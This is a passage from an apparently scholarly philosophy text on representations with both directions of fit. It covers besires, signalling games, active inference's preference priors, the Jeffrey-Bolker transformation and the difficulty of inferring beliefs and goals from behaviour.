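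Millikan thinks people also have states that do both jobs. If a person's brain guides her actions by storing what she is going to do, it could use the same representation to predict her future when she makes other plans, without wasting space on a second copy. On this view, an intention is both directive and descriptive, with the same content in both roles. Millikan assumes that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, and Bratman's absent-minded cyclist is a counterexample. Her account of social norms does not depend on this assumption. A child who hears "We don't eat peas with our fingers" learns both what people do and what she is to do.

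In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that if we add pushmi-pullyu representations to the core principles of teleosemantics, then every representation is one, even an ordinary belief. Teleosemantics is the family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain content by biological function. A defender could answer that the case for these states is based on how simple animals manage without inference, so it would still hold if teleosemantics were wrong.

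### Hope as a besire

Some philosophers have suggested that moral judgements are "besires", states that are both belief-like and desire-like. A judgement that one ought to help a stranger seems open to correction, as beliefs are, and also seems to move people to act. Michael Smith rejected besires because a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to last, and a single state cannot tend to do both.

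*A State of Besire* (2021) proposes hope as an example. An author whose self-published novel has sold 20 copies may hope to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, a criticism that applies to beliefs but not to mere desires, and it tends to vanish once someone else has won. But when the contrary evidence is weaker, hope outlasts belief. If an employee's boss tells him he won't get a raise, he will probably stop believing that he will, but he may go on hoping that she will change her mind. A state can therefore tend to persist despite weak contrary evidence and still tend to vanish when that evidence is strong.

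This test seems too easy to pass. A single-minded agent keeps its goal through setbacks and drops it once it is sure the goal is impossible, so its goal would also count as a besire. The charge of groundlessness is better evidence, since nobody calls a goal groundless just because success is unlikely.

Smith also argued that any apparent besire is a belief and a desire that happen to occur together. *A State of Besire* replies with the example of Vera and Alex, who each receive a lottery ticket. Both want to win and believe that winning is possible but unlikely. Alex hopes to win, and keeps thinking about what he would buy. Vera does not let herself hope, because she doesn't want to be disappointed. The example shows that hoping takes more than this belief and this desire. But the extra element may be a habit of imagining success. Alex's hope would then be a combination of a belief, a desire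 and a habit, not a single state with two directions of fit.

### Changing both sides at once

Laitinen argues in *Against representations with two directions of fit* that no representation can have both directions of fit towards the same content. Suppose a list includes bananas and there are none in the basket. If the list were both a detective's record of the basket and a shopping list, its owner should cross out "bananas" and also put bananas in the basket. There would then be bananas in the basket but none on the list, so both would have to change again, and so on for ever. If direction of fit is a matter of tendencies instead of norms, the two tendencies would cancel out.

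Laitinen's argument is mainly against Searle, who held that declarations have both directions of fit. When a group accepts squirrel pelt as money, its acceptance both represents the pelt as money and makes it money. Laitinen does not deny that such acceptance can create facts, but points out that causing something is different from having a direction of fit, since a stone can break a window without having any direction of fit.

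Laitinen argues that even if a genuine declaration cannot fail, and so never mismatches the world, we can still ask what should happen if it did. We can distinguish an infallible god's beliefs from her desires in the same way, by asking whether the representation or the world would be at fault in a mismatch. Searle replied to Laitinen that declarations can fail, and that the fault is sometimes in the representation and sometimes in the world. Laitinen thinks this amounts to having two representations with the same content.

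The argument does not apply to the hen's call because the call's two contents differ. The call is mistaken if there is no food, and it goes unheeded if a chick stays away. The argument is harder to avoid for intentions, which have only one content as Millikan describes them. But someone who intends to catch the 8:15 and is running late can either hurry or stop expecting to catch it, and does not have to do both.

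The endless reversal also depends on treating every content as simply true or false, as Laitinen does for simplicity. Suppose a robot predicts that its arm is 10 cm above the table when the arm is resting on it. The robot revises its prediction by 30% of the gap and raises its arm by 30% of the gap, so the prediction is now 7 cm and the arm is at 3 cm. After another step they are at 5.8 cm and 4.2 cm. In general, if the robot closes a fraction a of the gap by revising and a fraction b by moving,

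new gap = (1 − a − b) × old gap.

With a = b = 0.3, the gap shrinks from 10 to 4 to 1.6. With a = b = 1, the gap stays the same size but changes sign, which is Laitinen's reversal. A graded state can therefore have both directions of fit as long as neither side changes too much at once.

### When signals separate into two kinds

Signalling games, which Lewis introduced in 1969, help show when a signal does both jobs. In the simplest game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two messages. A receiver sees only the message and chooses one of two acts. Each act is right for a different state, and both players get a point if the receiver chooses the act that is right for the actual state.

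*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes how a sender and a receiver could learn to coordinate without any agreement. The sender has an urn for each state, with a ball for each message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, with a ball for each act. They draw balls at random to decide what to do, and after each success they add another ball of the kind they drew. Over many rounds, the sender can come to use message 1 for state 1, and the receiver can come to respond to it with act 1.

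Message 1 could then mean "the world is in state 1" or "do act 1", and nothing in the game favours either reading. In *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, Franke (2012) observes that signals in such games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives.

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, separates indicative from imperative signals by adding deliberation, which can be any processing of information. Following a suggestion of Lewis's, he counts a signal as imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not, and as indicative if it is the other way round. The vervet monkeys' leopard call would be imperative, because the monkeys have to climb immediately. Their snake call would be indicative, because monkeys that hear it stand on two legs and look around before deciding what to do.

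California ground squirrels usually give one alarm call for predators on the ground and another for predators in the air. But they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close, and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the "air" call is an order to act fast, while the "ground" call gives information about a predator that is approaching slowly.

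In his first model, the players get a point only if the receiver chooses the right act and the right player deliberates. Simulated populations always ended up with one imperative signal and one indicative signal. In a second model, the players also get half a point for the right act if the wrong player deliberates. About 80% of populations still developed one signal of each kind. In the rest, the same player always deliberated, so both signals were of the same kind.

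Kevin Zollman objected that even in the successful outcomes, each message gives complete information about both the state and the act. Chen explains Zollman's alternative, which has two receivers who must do different things. Suppose Carla cooks and Dan washes up on odd dates, and they swap on even dates. A housemate who knows the date shows each of them a red or blue card. There are two kinds of convention they could use:

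| Convention | Odd date | Even date | Meaning of a red card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Red to both | Blue to both | "The date is odd" |
| Directive | Red to Carla, blue to Dan | Blue to Carla, red to Dan | "Cook" |

Under either convention, Carla sees a red card on odd dates and cooks, so we could not tell whether the card was a report or an order by watching only her. We could tell by also watching Dan, because a red card leads the two of them to do different things under the assertive convention, and the same thing on different dates under the directive one. A signal with one user and one use can do both jobs. It becomes more like a belief when different users, or one user with different goals, can act on it in different ways.

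In Zollman's game, though, a population has only reports or only orders, and no part of his messages or Huttegger's marks which kind they are. In Chen's own game, messages have two parts, and the receiver can see a fact that the sender cannot. In one type of outcome, the first part of the message indicates whether that fact matters. If it does not, the receiver can act on the message alone, and Chen reads the message as imperative. If it does, the receiver has to combine the message with the fact, and Chen reads the message as indicative. The second part has the same content in both cases, like the two sentences about the office door.

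Simulated players learned such a language in about a third of the runs that ended in perfect coordination. In the rest of those runs, some part of the message had no constant meaning of its own. Chen accepts that one could read the marker as just another report, about whether the further fact matters. Chen suggests ruling out that reading by making the receiver's decision to consult the further fact part of the game.

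### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of perception and action. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of how the hidden state of the world produces its observations. If its observations differ from its predictions, it can revise its hypotheses about the world, as the detective does, or act so that later observations fit the predictions, as the shopper does.

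The theory also represents what the agent wants as probabilities. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as "prior beliefs" that constrain planning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that bring high rewards. According to *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019), active inference replaces the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes.

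The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy and favours plans with low scores. As *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) explains, the score depends on how well the expected observations match the agent's preferences and on how much the agent expects to learn from them. Suppose someone in a cold room has a preference prior of 0.9 for being warm and 0.1 for being cold. She expects to be warm with probability 0.95 if she lights a fire and 0.2 if she does nothing, and neither plan would teach her anything. The cost of each outcome is the negative logarithm of its preference prior, which is about 0.11 for warm and 2.30 for cold. The scores are:

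- light the fire: 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.22
- do nothing: 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 2.30 = 1.86

She therefore lights the fire.

In planning as inference, the agent conditions on success. It assumes that it has achieved its goal and infers which action it took. If the person in the cold room starts with a probability of 0.5 for each plan and conditions on being warm, the probability that she lights the fire is

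(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

A visitor who found the room warm could use the same calculation to infer that someone had lit a fire. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that perception conditions on past observations, while a naive version of this method conditions on desired future outcomes. Abductive logic programming similarly treats explaining and planning alike, and an agent using it can also confuse the two.

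Planning as inference can lead to wishful thinking. Suppose a woman wants to be warm, but a fire will warm her room only if the wood is dry, and the wood is probably damp. If she assumes that she lit the fire and got warm, she will infer that the wood was probably dry. Planning on that basis would make her overrate the fire. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* notes that planning as inference is optimistic if the agent's beliefs about how the world changes are free to adjust to the assumed success. Other types of inference give different planners.

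On Clark's account in *Beyond desire?*, an agent guided entirely by probabilities still has desires and motivations, which emerge as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape its predictions. A more radical view would eliminate desire, leaving an agent that has only predictions and acts only to reduce the mismatch between them and its observations. On that view, Hume's followers would be wrong that action needs a desire as well as a belief.

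Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) treats the agent's updated probabilities for hidden states as belief-like and its prior preferences over observations as desire-like.

The example of the cold room supports this reply. The person gives being warm a probability of 0.9 as a preference, but only 0.2 as a prediction of what will happen if she does nothing. If both numbers were beliefs about the same evening, they would be inconsistent. She uses the 0.2 to predict and the 0.9 to choose. If the room turns out colder than she thought, she lowers the prediction and keeps the preference, and Michael Smith used this difference to distinguish desires from beliefs. *Expected Free Energy-based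 Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) likewise lists the preference prior separately from the agent's model of the world.

The preference prior also differs from a probability in how it can be changed. *Active inference: demystified and compared* notes that adding the same number to the logarithm of every preference doesn't affect which plan is chosen. For instance, if we added 1 to the logarithms for warm and cold, the scores of both plans would change by the same amount and she would still light the fire. We couldn't make the same change to her predictions, because the probabilities of warm and cold have to add up to 1. The preference prior is therefore closer to a scale of desirability written in the notation of probability.

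But preference priors can change. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) notes that an agent may adopt different priorities over time, and agents can also learn their preferences. If the person in the cold room learned her preferences only from what she usually observed, years in a cold house would lower the 0.9 until she stopped lighting fires. Sen suggested that something similar had happened to women who became content with poor health. Such a prior would direct her actions and still follow the evidence as a belief does. So active inference keeps goals distinct from beliefs only if something stops the preference priors from simply following what the agent observes.

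### Different beliefs and desires behind the same preferences

The other challenge arises even if beliefs and desires are always separate states. Suppose an observer knows all of a person's preferences, in the sense of which news she would rather hear. In Jeffrey's decision theory, this may not be enough to work out her credences. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, which also takes its name from the mathematician Ethan Bolker, turns one set of credences C and desirabilities V into another that fits exactly the same preferences:

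C′(X) = C(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

We can choose any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions: ad − bc is greater than 0, cV(X) + d is greater than 0 for every X with a credence above 0, and cV(T) + d equals 1, where T is a sentence that has to be true. The last condition makes the new credences add up to 1.

For example, someone has planned a picnic and thinks a dry day and a wet day equally likely. A dry day has a desirability of 1 for her and a wet day −1, so V(T) is 0. If we choose a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, we get:

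| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Old credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old desirability | 1 | −1 |
| New credence | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| New desirability | 1 / 1.5 = 2/3 | −1 / 0.5 = −2 |

On the old numbers, she thinks a dry day and a wet day are equally likely, and she would like a dry day as much as she would dislike a wet one. On the new numbers, she is fairly confident the day will be dry, would be only mildly pleased if it were, and dreads rain. In both cases, she ranks a dry day above no news, and no news above a wet day.

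They also agree on how to rank less specific news. Credence multiplied by desirability is the same before and after, 0.5 for dry and −0.5 for wet. By Jeffrey's averaging formula, news with old desirability V therefore has new desirability V / (1 + V/2), which rises whenever V rises. Suppose half of the wet possibilities involve thunder, which she does not mind more than ordinary rain. The news that there will be no thunder rules out that half, so its old desirability is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3 and its new one is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.875 = 2/7. In both cases, it is better than no news and worse than the news that the day will be dry.

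An observer might try to find out her credences by offering her a choice between a small prize if the day is dry and the same prize if it is wet. If she has no preference, she seems to think the two equally likely. But on the new numbers, the prize adds less desirability on a dry day than on a wet one, which offsets the difference in credence. The observer can infer her credences from her choice only by assuming that the prize is worth the same to her in any weather.

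The transformation cannot change her credences if her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV(X) + d would then be negative for some X unless c were 0. It also does not turn beliefs into desires. Both descriptions include credences and desirabilities, and they differ only in how much each contributes to her preferences.

### Agents that may be irrational

The picnicker is rational on both descriptions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption and found a wider range of explanations. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything else that affects what the agent does, including its beliefs and biases. An observer can see only the behaviour.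 If a traveller always turns left at a fork, for example, each of these pairs explains it:

| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the greatest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the smallest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Turn left, whatever the rewards are |

A traveller who goes left may want to go left, may want to go right but always choose the worst way of getting what he wants, or may want nothing. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

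Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not help here, because strange pairs like the last two are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. Changing "greatest" to "smallest" and reversing the signs of the rewards hardly makes the description longer. The true account of a person's goals and biases is probably more complicated than some of these pairs, so preferring simplicity could even lead the observer away from it.

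Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply. For example, an observer might assume that people who say they made a mistake are usually right. If Bratman's cyclist was annoyed with himself when he got home, the observer could then conclude that he had wanted to stop at the bookstore and forgot. Without that assumption, the observer would have to explain the annoyance as well.

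### Conditional attitudes, new information and internal structure

*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats the lack of unique credences in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of the general problem that behaviour does not settle what people believe and want. Its solution is to include preferences between conditional sentences, such as "if it is wet, there will be a tent". How much the picnicker welcomes this sentence should depend partly on how likely she thinks rain is, so her attitude to it gives the observer extra information. The dissertation proves that a rational ranking of enough conditionals determines a single set of credences, as well as desirabilities up to the choice of scale.

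This proof requires a person's credence in a conditional to equal their credence in its "then" part given its "if" part. Lewis showed in 1976 that this can't hold if the conditional always expresses the same proposition, so the dissertation lets the proposition vary with the context, as Hájek and Pettit did with the word "good". The observer also has to find out what the person would choose among conditional options, which ordinary behaviour may never reveal.

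Another reply, watching what the person does when she learns something new, does not work by itself against the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, even though beliefs should respond to evidence in a way that goals do not. If the picnicker learns that there will be no thunder, her credence in a dry day rises to 2/3 on the old numbers and to 6/7 on the new ones. The two descriptions still agree about all her preferences, because she now wants each thing as much as she previously wanted it together with no thunder, and the descriptions already agreed on how she ranked those combinations.

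New information helps if the observer also assumes something about what the agent should believe. If she has just read a reliable forecast that gives a 50% chance of rain, and she normally trusts forecasts, then 0.5 is a more plausible credence for her than 0.75. The same applies to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assume that the observer already knows what an agent would do after any observation, so more observations of its behaviour cannot separate its beliefs from its goals without an assumption about how beliefs respond to evidence.

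Suppose the traveller turns left because there is food on the left, and turns right when somebody moves the food. A planner that contained a complete search for food could explain this even if the reward were always 0. But if the observer also looked inside such an agent, they would find something that worked as a goal in the part labelled "planner".

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes that a state that directs action counts as a representation only if it could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours, and if small changes in the state would change the outcome by a correspondingly small amount. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, can make the monkey grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, so it represents grasping. A nerve cell in the spine that makes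 one muscle contract is only a trigger rather than a representation.

Ward argues that the function of a movement does not show that an organism represents a goal. A bacterium may whip its tail to reach food at one time and to escape danger at another, yet its internal workings may be very simple. Her test requires an experimenter to change the state or the obstacles and see what happens to the outcome. The program with separate slots for an agent's beliefs and desires passed a test of this general kind for beliefs.

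Internal evidence would rule out many of the strange explanations, but perhaps not all. An engineer can write the same program to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost, so we cannot tell from the sign of the stored number whether the agent wants what the number measures. Finding the number 0.75 inside the picnicker's head would not settle whether it was a credence, either. The 0.9 in the cold room is also written as a probability, and it counts as a preference only because of how the agent uses it and what makes it change.
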